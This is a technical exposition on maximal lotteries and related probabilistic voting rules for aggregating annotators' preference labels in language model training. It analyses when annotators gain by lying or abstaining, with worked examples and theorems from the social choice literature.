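Brandt and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the rule to return a degenerate lottery only if that lottery is the unique maximal one. Choosing a strict maximal lottery also works, because a strict lottery always returns the same response only if that response is a Condorcet winner. In the example, a strict lottery must mix a and b. When an odd number of annotators label every pair without ties, the maximal lottery is unique, so the problem can't arise.

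### The lie in profile P

The annotator in profile P who ranks c first, a second and b third can lie to make response a win with certainty. Response a then beats each of the others by one vote, so k and m′ are both 1 and the bound on her PC gain is zero. Her gain equals the bound, since she is indifferent under PC between lying and reporting truthfully. The bound doesn't limit her gain in expected utility. If c is worth 1 to her and b is worth 0, that gain is positive when a is worth more than 1/2.

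An annotator with the same ranking who values a less may have a reason to lie in the opposite direction. Suppose the other two annotators have the rankings a, c, b and b, a, c. If all three report honestly, a beats both other responses by 2 to 1. If she reports c, b, a instead, b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by one vote, and every response has probability 1/3. Under PC she is indifferent between this lottery and a, because the lottery is as likely to give her c as b. But if a is worth less than 1/2 to her, the lottery has a higher expected utility than getting a for certain.

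So the first lie benefits annotators who value the middle response highly, and the second benefits those who don't, although neither is beneficial under PC. Since expected utility is usually the better measure for a deployed model, weak PC1-strategyproofness protects less than it appears to. The guarantee for absolute winners still holds.

### Counting only who wins

Hoang studies a variant of maximal lotteries that records which response wins each majority vote but not by how much, so every margin counts as 1, −1 or 0. If there is a Condorcet winner, this variant protects it against any number of liars who share the same ranking.

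To prove this, let a be the Condorcet winner, and let q be the maximal lottery after the lie. The liars can't overturn a majority they disagree with, because they already vote against it when honest. So every response they prefer to a still loses to a under the reported labels, and any response that beats a is one they like less than a. Since q is maximal, it is at least as likely to return a response that beats a as one that loses to a. It is therefore at least as likely to return something the liars like less than a as something they like more, so by PC they don't gain.

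In the example with 15 annotators, the variant gives each response probability 1/3 after the lie. The seven liars are as likely to get b as c, so they gain nothing. Under the ordinary maximal lottery they do gain, because their lie turns c's heavy defeat by a into a clear victory for c. Hoang also proves that, among rules that use only the winner of each majority vote, this variant is the only one that, whenever a Condorcet winner exists, picks it and gives no group with a shared ranking a reason to lie.

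Groups whose members have different rankings can still gain by lying. Hoang shows that no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can prevent this in general, even if only two of seven voters lie. His variant prevents it when preferences are one-dimensional, for example when responses run from terse to detailed and each annotator likes a response less the further it is from her ideal on either side. The preferences in the 15-annotator example have this structure, so this guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary maximal lotteries. Nash learning approximates ordinary maximal lotteries, since its preference model estimates the size of each majority.

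### How often there is a Condorcet winner

Much of this protection depends on whether a Condorcet winner exists. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker estimated how often one does by drawing 100,000 random profiles for each combination of numbers of voters and options. They treated all profiles as equally likely, ignoring which voter holds which ranking.

| Responses | 5 annotators | 51 annotators | 501 annotators |
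|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

Brandl and colleagues expect the true frequencies to be higher, because real preferences are more alike than random ones. They cite Gehrlein and Lepelley, who reviewed 37 empirical studies and concluded that majority cycles probably occur but are not widespread.

Elections usually have few candidates, though, and the table shows how quickly Condorcet winners become rarer as options are added. There may well be a Condorcet winner when annotators compare five responses to a prompt, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect a strict one to be rare when the lottery ranges over everything a language model could write. An annotator's honest labels would then usually lead to a mixture of responses, and the PC1 guarantee would protect against her lies only if they made a single response certain.

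## Whether annotators gain by taking part

An annotator who dislikes the result of her honest labels can lie or skip the task. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, argue that abstaining may be a more serious problem than lying. Finding a lie that helps her can take a difficult computation, but to check whether abstaining helps, she only has to work out the result with and without her own labels. Many people also think it is wrong to lie about their preferences but acceptable to abstain.

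### The no-show paradox

In 1983, Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams showed that voters sometimes get a better result by abstaining under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates one by one. They named this the no-show paradox. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that with at least four candidates and at least 25 potential voters, the paradox affects every deterministic, Condorcet-consistent rule. A deterministic rule picks a single winner, and a Condorcet-consistent rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. With three candidates or fewer, some of these rules avoid the paradox.

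Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the number of voters to 12 using a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. The number can't go any lower, because the solver also found a rule that avoids the paradox for four candidates and up to 11 voters. The rule is a table with 1,204,215 entries.

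One of their proofs needs 17 voters but is short enough to give here. It starts with ten annotators and four responses:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | b, d, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |

Suppose a deterministic, Condorcet-consistent rule never makes anyone worse off for taking part and picks a or b in this profile. (If it picks c or d, the argument is the same, because swapping a with d and b with c leaves the profile unchanged.) Now two annotators with the ranking a, b, c, d join. The rule must still pick a or b, because otherwise one of them would have done better by staying away.

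- If it picks a, let three annotators with the ranking a, c, b, d join. Their favourite was already winning, so the rule must still pick a. But c now beats every other response by one vote.
- If it picks b, let five annotators with the ranking b, a, c, d join. The rule must still pick b, but a now beats every other response.

Both cases contradict Condorcet-consistency.

This argument need not apply to a lottery. After the first two annotators join, the maximal lottery gives a probability 1/6, b 1/3 and c 1/2. If the three annotators with the ranking a, c, b, d then join, c becomes certain. They lose a 1/6 chance of a but avoid a 1/3 chance of b, which they like less than c, so they are better off by PC. The five annotators in the other case also gain, because they lose a 1/3 chance of b but avoid a 1/2 chance of c.

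### The participation theorem

In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, Brandl and colleagues prove that, under maximal lotteries, taking part never leaves an annotator worse off in PC terms. An annotator's PC gain from replacing lottery q with lottery p is how much more often p returns the response they prefer than q does. Summed over all annotators, these gains equal the expected majority margin of p against q. No lottery has a positive expected margin against a maximal lottery, so replacing a maximal lottery can't produce a positive total PC gain.

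Suppose a group joins some annotators who are already taking part. Let q be the maximal lottery without the group and p the maximal lottery with it. The group's total gain from the change is everyone's total gain minus that of the others. Since a gain from q to p is a loss of the same size from p to q, we can write this as

group's gain from q to p = everyone's gain from q to p + others' gain from p to q.

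The first term on the right is at least zero because p is maximal for everyone's labels. The second is at least zero because q is maximal for the others' labels. So the group's total gain is at least zero.

Under maximal lotteries, taking part never makes a single annotator worse off by PC. The members of a group can't all gain by staying away together, whether they compare lotteries by PC or by SD. These results hold however the developer breaks ties between maximal lotteries. They also hold for annotators whose labels are intransitive or cover only some of the pairs, if we measure their gains by the labels they give.

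### Which other rules have this property

Few other rules satisfy participation in this summed form. A rule is homogeneous if replacing every annotator with the same number of copies leaves the lottery unchanged. Brandl and colleagues prove that a homogeneous, Condorcet-consistent rule with summed participation always returns a maximal lottery.

To see why, suppose such a rule returns a lottery p that is not maximal. Then some response x has a positive expected margin m against p. Replace every annotator with k copies. By homogeneity, the rule still returns p. Now let a group join that has one annotator with the opposite ranking for each annotator already there, plus one more who ranks x first. The opposite rankings cancel the original ones, so only the last annotator's preferences affect the margins. This makes x the Condorcet winner, so the rule must return x with certainty. The original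 annotators gain km in total, so those with the opposite rankings lose km. The last annotator gains at most 1. If k is large enough, the group therefore loses by joining, which contradicts summed participation.

Brandl and colleagues also give a version of this result that does not assume Condorcet-consistency. It assumes instead that adding two annotators with opposite rankings never changes the lottery, and that every response is certain to win in at least one profile.

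The result depends on measuring gains by PC and adding them up. A rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise gives every response the same probability, fails this summed condition, even though no group can make all its members better off by SD by staying away. For example, suppose two annotators have the rankings c, d, a, b and d, c, a, b. Since c and d tie, there is no Condorcet winner, and each response has probability 1/4. If an annotator with the ranking a, b, c, d joins, c beats every other response by one vote and is chosen with certainty. She loses a 1/2 chance of something better than c and avoids only a 1/4 chance of something worse. The two lotteries are incomparable by SD, so the weaker condition doesn't count this as a loss.

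### An annotator who may lose by taking part

An annotator who judges lotteries by expected utility can lose by taking part, even when the developer uses maximal lotteries. Suppose nine annotators compare three responses. Three rank them a > b > c, three rank them b > c > a, and three rank them c > a > b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by six votes to three, and the maximal lottery gives each response probability 1/3.

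A tenth annotator joins with the ranking a, b, c. The margins of a over b and of b over c rise to 4, while the margin of c over a falls to 2. By the formula for three responses, the new lottery gives probability 2/5 to a, 1/5 to b and 2/5 to c. Her favourite, a, has become more likely, but so has c, the response she likes least. The probability of c rises because it is proportional to the margin of a over b, which she increased.

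By PC she is exactly indifferent: each lottery returns the better response with probability 1/3, and the remaining third is a tie. For expected utility, let a be worth 1 to her, c worth 0 and b worth t. Without her labels, the lottery is worth (1 + t)/3. With them, it is worth 2/5 + t/5. The difference is

(1 − 2t)/15,

so she gains if t is below 1/2 and loses if it is above. If b is almost as good as a, taking part costs her nearly 1/15 of the difference in value between her best and worst responses.

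The effect of one annotator shrinks as the number of annotators grows. If n annotators are evenly divided among the same three rankings, her expected gain from taking part is 2(1 − 2t)/(3(n + 1)). With 300 annotators, she can lose at most about 0.2% of the difference in value between her best and worst outcomes. Several annotators with the same ranking can lose more. If two join the original nine, the lottery gives a and c probability 5/11 each and b only 1/11. If four join, a becomes the Condorcet winner and they all get their favourite. So a small group that values b highly may be better off not taking part, even though a slightly larger group with the same preferences would gain by doing so.

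### Why the PC gain is exactly zero

Her indifference by PC has a general explanation. A maximal lottery has an expected margin of zero against every response it can return. As in the sure-thing proof, this is because none of these margins is negative and they average to the lottery's margin against itself, which is zero.

This applies to both terms in the proof of the participation theorem. Everyone's gain from q to p is the expected margin of p against q, computed from everyone's labels, and it is zero if p can return every response that q can. Likewise, the others' gain from p to q is zero if q can return every response that p can. If joining changes only the probabilities and not which responses are possible, both terms are zero, and so is the group's total gain. A single annotator is then indifferent by PC, and in a group, one member can gain only if another loses.

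To gain by PC, an annotator therefore has to change which responses are possible. Brandl and colleagues give an example with three annotators, who rank the responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. When all three take part, each response has probability 1/3. If the annotator who ranks a first stays away, a is no longer possible, and every mixture of b and c is a maximal lottery. If the developer's rule for choosing among these lotteries gives b and c probability 1/2 each, she gains 1/3 by PC from taking part.

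When there are many annotators and no majority is close, one more annotator will usually only shift the probabilities. The theorem then guarantees that she is indifferent by PC, which gives her little reason to take part. We can also infer little from it about her expected utility, which is usually the better measure for a deployed model.

### Participation for every utility function

Strong SD-participation is the basic participation condition with lotteries compared by stochastic dominance (SD), so taking part can't leave an annotator worse off in expectation, whatever her utilities. The example of the tenth annotator shows that maximal lotteries fail this condition.

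Brandt and colleagues' work with the SAT solver shows that, with four or more responses and at least 12 annotators, every other Condorcet-consistent rule also fails strong SD-participation. For 17 annotators, we can adapt the proof given earlier by replacing "the rule picks a" with "a has positive probability". Suppose a or b has positive probability in the profile with ten annotators. After two annotators with the ranking a, b, c, d join, strong SD-participation implies that a or b still has positive probability. If a does, the three annotators who rank a first should not make it less likely by joining, but c becomes certain when they join. If b does, the same contradiction arises when the five annotators who rank b first join. Randomising therefore removes the paradox under PC but not under expected utility, at least for rules that always choose the Condorcet winner.

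### Strict participation

An annotator who can't lose by taking part may still not bother if she has nothing to gain. Strict participation requires that she benefit whenever an improvement is possible, which gives her a reason to take part. Maximal lotteries fail this too. When a Condorcet winner has a large margin, one more annotator doesn't change the result. In the example with ten annotators, the extra annotator changes the result but doesn't gain by PC.

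In their paper on PC preferences, Brandt and colleagues prove that other rules with some of the same strengths can't do better. With four or more responses, no rule satisfies strict PC-participation if it is anonymous (it treats all annotators alike), neutral (it treats all responses alike) and PC-efficient (like SD-efficient, but with PC as the comparison).

The proof starts with ten annotators and four responses, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Six annotators rank *a* first, one for each possible order of the other three. Two rank *b* first and *a* second, and two rank *c* first and *a* second. The annotators in each of these pairs rank the remaining two responses in opposite orders.

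1. Responses b and c are in the same position, so they must have equal probability. Any such lottery other than a for certain is worse by PC for the six who rank a first and no better for the other four. By PC-efficiency, the rule must return a for certain.
2. An annotator with the ranking d, a, b, c joins. Since she would prefer d to a, strict participation requires that she gain. The probability of d must now exceed that of b and c combined.
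3. Another annotator joins with the ranking d, a, c, b. Now b, c and d are all in the same position and must have equal probability. If that probability were positive, everyone would prefer a for certain, so the rule must again return a for certain.

But taking part made the last annotator worse off. She preferred the lottery as it was before she joined, because it was more likely to return d than b or c.

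Brandt and colleagues construct a rule that meets all these conditions for three responses. For four or more, they say maximal lotteries provide as much participation as PC-efficiency allows. This is true if we measure both properties by PC. If we measure them by SD, and annotators have strict rankings, random dictatorship is efficient and satisfies strict participation.

### The Borda count and random dictatorship

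*Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, 2016) compares several randomised rules by stochastic dominance (SD). Strict maximal lotteries fail strong SD-participation. Picking at random among the responses with the highest Borda count satisfies it, but not the strict version. Random serial dictatorship, which extends random dictatorship to annotators who are indifferent between some responses, satisfies both.

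All three rules give each response probability 1/3 for the nine annotators in the earlier example. They differ once the tenth annotator, with the ranking a, b, c, has joined:

| Rule | a | b | c | Never worse by SD for taking part | Always better when possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | no | no |
| Borda count, random tie-breaking | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Random dictatorship | 2/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | yes | yes |

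Joining can't hurt an annotator under the Borda count because she gives more points to responses she ranks higher. Suppose y was a winner before she joined and x is a winner now. Then x had at most as many points as y before and has at least as many now, so she must have given x at least as many points as y. She therefore ranks none of the current winners below any of the previous ones, and the outcome either improves for her or stays the same, whatever her utility function.

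One annotator's points may be too few to change the winner, so the Borda count fails strict participation. When a group joins, a new winner must have at least as many points in total from its members as an old one, so the members can't all be worse off.

Under random dictatorship, an annotator who joins n others multiplies the probability of each existing result by n/(n + 1) and adds 1/(n + 1) to the probability of her favourite. She therefore gains under every utility function, unless her favourite was already certain. But the gain is small when there are many annotators, and may not be worth the effort of labelling.

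This advantage also doesn't extend to groups. Suppose three annotators rank d first, so random dictatorship returns d with certainty. If three others with the rankings a, d, b, c; b, d, c, a; and c, d, a, b all join, d has probability 1/2 and the other responses have 1/6 each. Each newcomer then has a 1/6 chance of something better than d and a 1/3 chance of something worse. By PC, all three would be better off if they all stayed away, even though each gains by joining whatever the other two do. Maximal lotteries rule out such cases. Here, d is still the Condorcet winner after the three join, so the lottery doesn't change.

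Brandl and colleagues find a similar problem with random serial dictatorship when annotators can be indifferent between responses. In their example with four annotators, two of them are both better off if they stay away together. They gain in the sense of stochastic dominance (SD), and so under every utility function that fits their rankings.

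## The case against: lies that pay, alone and in coalition

The guarantees for honest annotators don't cover lies that only shift probability between responses the lottery can already return. When majority preferences form a cycle, such lies are often easy to find, and some benefit the annotator whatever their utilities are.

### One annotator, any utility function

Two annotators in profile P rank b first, c second and a third. When everyone reports honestly, the lottery gives probability 3/5 to a, the response these two like least. Brandt and colleagues consider what happens if one of the two annotators reports c, a, b instead. A simpler lie is to swap only her top two responses and report c, b, a.

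| Her report | g(a,b) | g(b,c) | g(c,a) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (honest) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If she reports c, a, b, a probability of 2/5 moves from her worst response to her second-best, and her favourite is as likely as under an honest report. If she reports c, b, a, her favourite becomes more likely and her worst response less likely. Both lotteries stochastically dominate the honest one, so they raise her expected utility under every utility function that fits her ranking.

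Which lie is better depends on how much she likes c. Let b be worth 1 to her, a worth 0 and c worth t. Reporting c, a, b gains her 2t/5, and reporting c, b, a gains her 2(1 + t)/15, so the first lie is better if t is above 1/2. The better lie always gains her at least 2/15 of the difference in value between her best and worst responses.

Whether the lies discussed earlier benefit annotators depends on whether they follow PC or expected utility. The lies here benefit them under either, and maximal lotteries fail even the weak form of SD-strategyproofness.

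Aziz and colleagues prove the same failure with five annotators whose rankings are a, c, b; a, b, c; b, c, a (twice); and c, a, b. Each majority has a margin of one, so each response has probability 1/3. If the annotator who ranks a, c, b reports a, b, c, the margin of b over c rises to 3. Her favourite, a, then has probability 3/5, and b and c have 1/5 each. She lied only about the order of b and c, so a developer who checked her labels on a would find nothing false.

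Her lie also turns the profile into P, so a developer who receives those five rankings can't tell whether a has probability 3/5 because everyone reported honestly or because somebody lied about b and c.

### Which labels to reverse

In the three-response formula, a label on one pair changes the weight of the response outside that pair, which explains both examples. Let a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a.

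An annotator who ranks a, c, b marks c above b, which reduces the margin of b over c. That margin sets the weight of her favourite, a. If she reverses the label, a becomes more likely, and b and c become less likely in the same proportion, so she always gains by SD. Every annotator who agrees with only one of the three majorities (those who rank a, c, b; c, b, a; or b, a, c) can gain in the same way, by swapping her lower two responses. The swap can't break the cycle, because it only widens an existing majority.

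An annotator who ranks a, b, c agrees with two of the majorities. Her label on a and b increases the margin of a over b, which sets the weight of c, her least favourite. If she swaps a and b, c becomes less likely and both of the others become more likely, so she again gains by SD. Swapping the top two responses also works for the rankings b, c, a and c, a, b, provided that the swap doesn't overturn the majority between them. With an odd number of annotators, that majority must have a margin of at least 3. In profile P, b beats c by at least this margin, so the annotators who rank b first can gain by swapping b and c.

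### Votes that hurt the response they support

An annotator who swaps her top two responses moves her favourite down in her report and thereby makes it more likely. A monotonic rule would not allow this: if an annotator moves a response up and changes nothing else, the response must not become less likely. Maximal lotteries are not monotonic. In a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a,

p(a) = g(b,c) / (g(a,b) + g(b,c) + g(c,a)).

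More votes for a over b raise g(a,b), which appears only in the denominator of p(a), so p(a) falls. In the last two rows of the table, the reports c, b, a and c, a, b differ only in the order of a and b, but a has probability 1/3 when the report ranks it last and 1/5 when the report ranks it second.

Response b becomes less likely in the same proportion, so a loses no ground to b. The whole benefit goes to c.

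Winning more votes can therefore make a response less likely, and people who support it may do better by voting against it.

### Two annotators who lie together

A Condorcet winner protects against a single liar under PC, but not against a coalition that is larger than the winner's smallest margin. Five annotators are enough to show this:

| Annotators | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
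| 2 | b, a, c | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b | c, a, b |
| 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c |

With honest labels, response a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 3 to 2. Since a is the Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with probability 1. The two annotators who rank b first then falsely mark c as better than a. Now c beats a by 4 to 1, and the other two results stay the same. The lottery gives b probability 3/5, and a and c probability 1/5 each.

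Under PC, each liar gains 2/5, because lying gives them a 3/5 chance of something better than a and a 1/5 chance of something worse. Their total gain of 4/5 equals the coalition bound for two liars and a margin of one. If b has utility 1, a has utility t and c has utility 0, lying gives each of them an expected utility of 3/5 + t/5 and honesty gives t, so both gain if t is below 3/4.

If only one of them lies, every margin is one and each response has probability 1/3. Under PC, the liar is indifferent between this lottery and getting response a for certain. Under expected utility, she gains if t is below 1/2 and loses if it is above. But if one is already lying, the other gains under SD by lying too, because this raises the probability of b from 1/3 to 3/5 and lowers the probabilities of both a and c.

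Suppose t is the same for both annotators. If t is below 1/2, each does better by lying whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. If t is between 1/2 and 3/4, neither wants to lie alone, but both gain if they lie together. A promise is then enough, because neither has a reason to break it. If t is above 3/4, both are better off if both are honest, but an annotator who expects the other to lie still does better by lying, so mutual suspicion could leave both worse off.

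Under Hoang's variant, which ignores the size of each majority, the two liars would gain nothing as measured by PC, just as the seven gained nothing in his example.

### How influence shrinks with numbers

One annotator among five can move a large share of the probability. To see what happens in a larger population, let S be the sum of the three margins in a cycle. If an annotator who ranks a, c, b swaps her lower two responses, the probability of a rises by

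2(1 − p(a)) / (S + 2).

When the margins grow in proportion to the number of annotators n, so does S, and her effect shrinks like 1/n. If each margin is 100, a's probability rises from 33.3% to about 33.8%. A gain this small may not be worth the effort of working out the lie, although swapping two responses takes no more work than marking them honestly.

A group of liars can still have a large effect. Suppose 300 annotators are evenly divided among the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each margin is 100, and each response has probability 1/3. If 40 of the annotators who rank a first report b, a, c, the margin of a over b falls to 20, and the lottery gives a and b probability 5/11 each and c only 1/11. All 100 annotators with the ranking a, b, c are better off by SD, including the 60 who didn't lie. The 40 don't need to trust one another, because each of their lies improves the result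 for everyone with that ranking.

But if 51 of them lie, b beats a and becomes the Condorcet winner, so a's probability drops from nearly one half to zero. Liars who value b almost as much as a would welcome this, but those who value b very little would have been better off reporting honestly.

### Jumps at a tie

When a majority is narrow, a few labels can move a large share of the probability in any population. Again let a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a. Suppose the margin of c over a shrinks towards zero while the other two stay fixed. The probability of b is proportional to this margin, so it vanishes, and the lottery approaches

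- a with probability g(b,c) / (g(a,b) + g(b,c)),
- c with probability g(a,b) / (g(a,b) + g(b,c)).

As soon as the margin becomes negative, a beats both other responses and gets probability 1, so all of c's probability jumps to a. When the margin is exactly zero, every mixture of a and c that gives a at least the share above is a maximal lottery, and the developer's tie-breaking rule determines which one is used.

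The jump is one half if the two fixed margins are equal, as in the example with English and Spanish speakers, but it can be much larger. Brandl and colleagues describe a profile in which 49 annotators rank c, a, b, 48 rank a, b, c, and 3 rank b, c, a. Here a beats b by 94, b beats c by 2, and c beats a by 4, so the maximal lottery gives c a probability of 94%, b 4% and a 2%. If three of the annotators who rank c first came to prefer a to c, a would be the Condorcet winner and its probability would rise from 2% to 100%.

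The 48 annotators who rank a first can't trigger this jump by lying, since they already mark a as better than c. But if all of them report b, a, c, then b beats both a and c by 51 to 49, and the lottery always returns b. They then get their second-best response for certain, instead of a 94% chance of their worst. The result is odd for the population as a whole, because 97 of the 100 annotators actually prefer a to b.

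A single liar gains little from a jump when there are only three responses. In the cycle above, suppose c beats a by one vote, and an annotator who ranks c, a, b reverses her label on c and a. This makes a certain. She avoids b, her worst response, but b had a probability of only 1/S, and she gives up her chance of c, her favourite. Her gain in expected utility is therefore less than 1/S of the difference in value between her best and worst responses. The same limit applies to an annotator who ranks b, a, c and reverses a one-vote win for a over c. She creates a cycle, but b, her favourite, gets a probability of only 1/S.

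### A large gain with four responses

The limit no longer holds with a fourth response. Brandl and colleagues give an example with three annotators, who rank the responses a, d, c, b; c, b, a, d; and b, d, a, c. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each. If the third annotator swaps her lowest two responses and reports b, d, c, a, then c beats a, and the lottery gives b, c and d probability 1/3 each. By lying about a and c, she has replaced a with d, which she prefers to a.

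We can extend this example to a larger population. Adding one annotator who ranks x, y, u, v and one who ranks v, u, x, y widens the majority of x over y by two. It changes no other margin, because the two annotators disagree on every other pair of responses. If we add ten such pairs of annotators for each majority in the example except that of a over c, we have 103 annotators. Response a then beats c by one vote, and each of the other five majorities has a margin of 21.

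| Report of the annotator who ranks b, d, a, c | b | d | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2% | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| b, d, c, a | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |

The annotator's honest labels almost always produce one of her two worst responses. If she reverses one label, she gets one of her two best responses two times out of three. The lie is a large gain by stochastic dominance (SD), and adding more annotators in the same way doesn't make it less effective.

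Aziz and colleagues describe the lies still possible under maximal lotteries as ways to skew the distribution, unlike drastic attacks such as replacing one certain response with another. In this example, though, one of 103 annotators, by lying, removes a response that the lottery would return half the time if everyone labeled honestly.

### How many profiles are vulnerable

A weak Condorcet winner is a response that loses to no other, though it may tie with some. Brandt and colleagues state that maximal lotteries are PC-manipulable in most profiles without a weak Condorcet winner. They attribute this result to later work by Brandl and colleagues, whose 2018 comparison of maximal lottery schemes had already proved a precise version of it. In that version, somebody can gain by lying whenever there is no weak Condorcet winner and every possible ranking occurs at least once.

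The second condition is easy to meet with three responses, which allow only six rankings. One annotator who agrees with only one of the three majorities is then enough to make the profile vulnerable. Five responses allow 120 rankings and ten allow more than 3.6 million, so the theorem won't apply to many realistic sets of labels. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a profile that doesn't meet it may still be vulnerable.

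Brandl and colleagues also tested how often a single annotator could gain by lying. They drew 2,000 random profiles for each combination of three to six responses and up to 29 annotators, and tried every false ranking for every type of annotator. They counted a lie only if it produced a better lottery by SD. As the number of annotators grew, the share of vulnerable profiles quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner, which is about a quarter for five responses. So in nearly every profile without a Condorcet winner, some annotator could gain by lying, whatever her utilities were. The variant that ignores the size of majorities was vulnerable much less often, and became less so as the number of annotators grew, because one annotator can rarely overturn a majority.

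These rates measure how often an annotator can gain by lying, not how much. With many annotators and wide margins, the gain may be tiny. Brandl and colleagues also argue that the problem largely disappears in elections, where Condorcet winners are common. But Condorcet winners may be rare among everything a language model could write. The argument also covers only lies by one person, and the two liars among five annotators succeeded even though there was a Condorcet winner.

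### What a liar needs to know

A defender of maximal lotteries can reply that these lies require good knowledge of the margins and may backfire. In the example of the coalition of two among five, suppose the annotator who ranks a first prefers c to b, rather than b to c. Response a is still the Condorcet winner under honest labels. If the two liars mark c as better than a, however, c beats a by 4 to 1 and b by 3 to 2. The lottery then picks c, their worst response, with certainty, because they were wrong about one label.

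The liars also have to predict how others will react. In the original example, the two annotators who rank c first could respond by reporting a, c, b. Three of the five reports would then rank a first, and a would again win with certainty.

The lie that helps so much with four responses is just as fragile. If a beats c by three votes instead of one, reversing one label no longer changes the winner of that comparison. It only reduces the margin, which lowers the probability of b, the liar's favourite, from 6.7% to 2.3% and leaves her worse off by SD. To use this lie safely, she must know the result of one comparison to within a single vote and how the other five turn out.

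Small lies in a three-response cycle require much less knowledge. An annotator whose true ranking is a, c, b gains by swapping c and b if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If the cycle runs the other way, the same lie makes a less likely. She needs to know the cycle's direction, but not the sizes of the margins. When the margins are wide, her possible gain and loss are almost equal, so she only has to be slightly more than 50% sure of the direction.

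Narrow margins raise the standard. If every margin is one and she has the direction wrong, her lie makes b, her least favourite, certain. With a worth 1 to her, c worth t and b worth 0, the lie is a good bet only if she is more than

(5 + 5t) / (9 + 3t)

sure of the direction. This is 56% when t is close to 0 and 83% when it is close to 1.

The reply is therefore strongest against lies with a large effect, which require precise information or a coordinated group. It does little against an annotator who guesses the direction of a cycle and reverses one label for a small expected gain.

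If many annotators do this, their lies may cancel out. Suppose that in the population of 300, 40 annotators from each of the three groups swap their top two responses. Every margin falls from 100 to 20, and each response again has probability 1/3. Nobody has gained, but the majorities now look much narrower than they are. Each further lie has about five times as much effect as before, and 11 more liars in one group can overturn a majority, compared with the 51 needed when everyone else is honest.

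## Whether any other rule does better

Annotators can gain by lying under maximal lotteries, but this counts against the rule only if a developer could use another rule that rewards fewer lies. Random dictatorship, which draws one annotator at random and returns her favourite response, rewards no lies when annotators act alone. It does so by ignoring majorities, and several theorems show that a rule can hardly avoid a tradeoff between respecting majorities and discouraging lies.

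### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship draws one of n annotators, each with probability 1/n, and selects the response she reports as her favourite. An annotator's report matters only if she is drawn. In that case, an honest report gets her favourite response, while a lie gets her either the same response or one she likes less. Honesty is therefore best under every utility function, so random dictatorship is strongly SD-strategyproof.

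Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with strict rankings and at least three responses, random dictatorship with equal chances is the only strongly SD-strategyproof rule that meets two modest requirements, anonymity and ex post efficiency. A rule is ex post efficient if it never returns a response when everyone prefers the same other response to it. Without anonymity, the chances may be unequal. Lederer (2024) notes in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory* that Gibbard credited the theorem to Hugo Sonnenschein.

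The proof uses two consequences of strong SD-strategyproofness:

- If an annotator rearranges her ranking but keeps the same responses above x, the probability of x stays the same.
- If she moves x up and changes nothing else, x does not become less likely.

The first property holds because neither of her two rankings can be a profitable lie for someone who truly holds the other. The responses above x must therefore have the same total probability under both reports, and so must those responses together with x. The probability of x is the difference between these totals, so it is also the same under both reports. A similar comparison gives the second property.

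Maximal lotteries violate both conditions. When three responses a, b and c form a majority cycle, a label comparing a with b changes the probability of c, and extra votes for a over b lower the probability of a.

Suppose the annotators form two groups, one that ranks x first and one that ranks y first. Efficiency and the first property together imply that only x and y can be chosen, and that the probability of x depends only on who is in the first group, not on which responses x and y are. This probability is the group's weight. The weights of the two groups add up to 1.

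With three groups, let X rank x, z, y, Y rank y, x, z, and Z rank z, y, x, with any other responses below these. If Z swaps z and y, the probability of x does not change, but Y and Z now both rank y first and act as one group, so the probability of x is the weight of X. By the same argument, the probability of y is the weight of Y and the probability of z is the weight of Z. These three weights add up to 1, so the weight of Y and Z together is the sum of their separate weights. Each annotator therefore has her own weight, and anonymity makes it 1/n.

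Finally, take any profile and any response x. Suppose every annotator who does not rank x first moves x to the bottom, which cannot raise x's probability, and then moves the same response y to the top, which does not change x's probability. The annotators now form two groups, one with x first and the other with y first and x last, so x's probability equals the weight of the annotators who rank it first. Its probability in the original profile was therefore at least this high. These lower bounds add up to 1 over all responses, so each response's probability is exactly its share of first places.

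### What random dictatorship costs

Suppose three annotators rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c, and one ranks c, a, b. Response a is an absolute winner, but random dictatorship returns it with probability only 3/5. Brandt and colleagues use this profile to show that random dictatorship is not PC-efficient. Always returning a would benefit the first three annotators and leave the other two indifferent under PC, since each of those two would lose a 1/5 chance of her favourite response and avoid a 1/5 chance of her worst.

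Random dictatorship also cannot select a compromise. Lederer points out that if all annotators have different favourites but share a second choice, the rule never returns that second choice. Suppose three annotators each have a different favourite among a, b and c, and all rank d second. Each gets her favourite a third of the time and something worse than d otherwise. If all three report d as their favourite, they get d for certain, which each of them prefers under PC, so a coalition can gain by lying even under random dictatorship. A maximal lottery would return d when all three report honestly, because d is the Condorcet winner.

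No rule that treats annotators alike can fully prevent coalitions from gaining by lying. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* shows that if all profiles are possible and the rule selects each response with certainty in some profile, only the dictatorship of a single annotator rules out joint lies that benefit every member of a coalition. A member counts as benefiting if she gains under at least one utility function consistent with her ranking.

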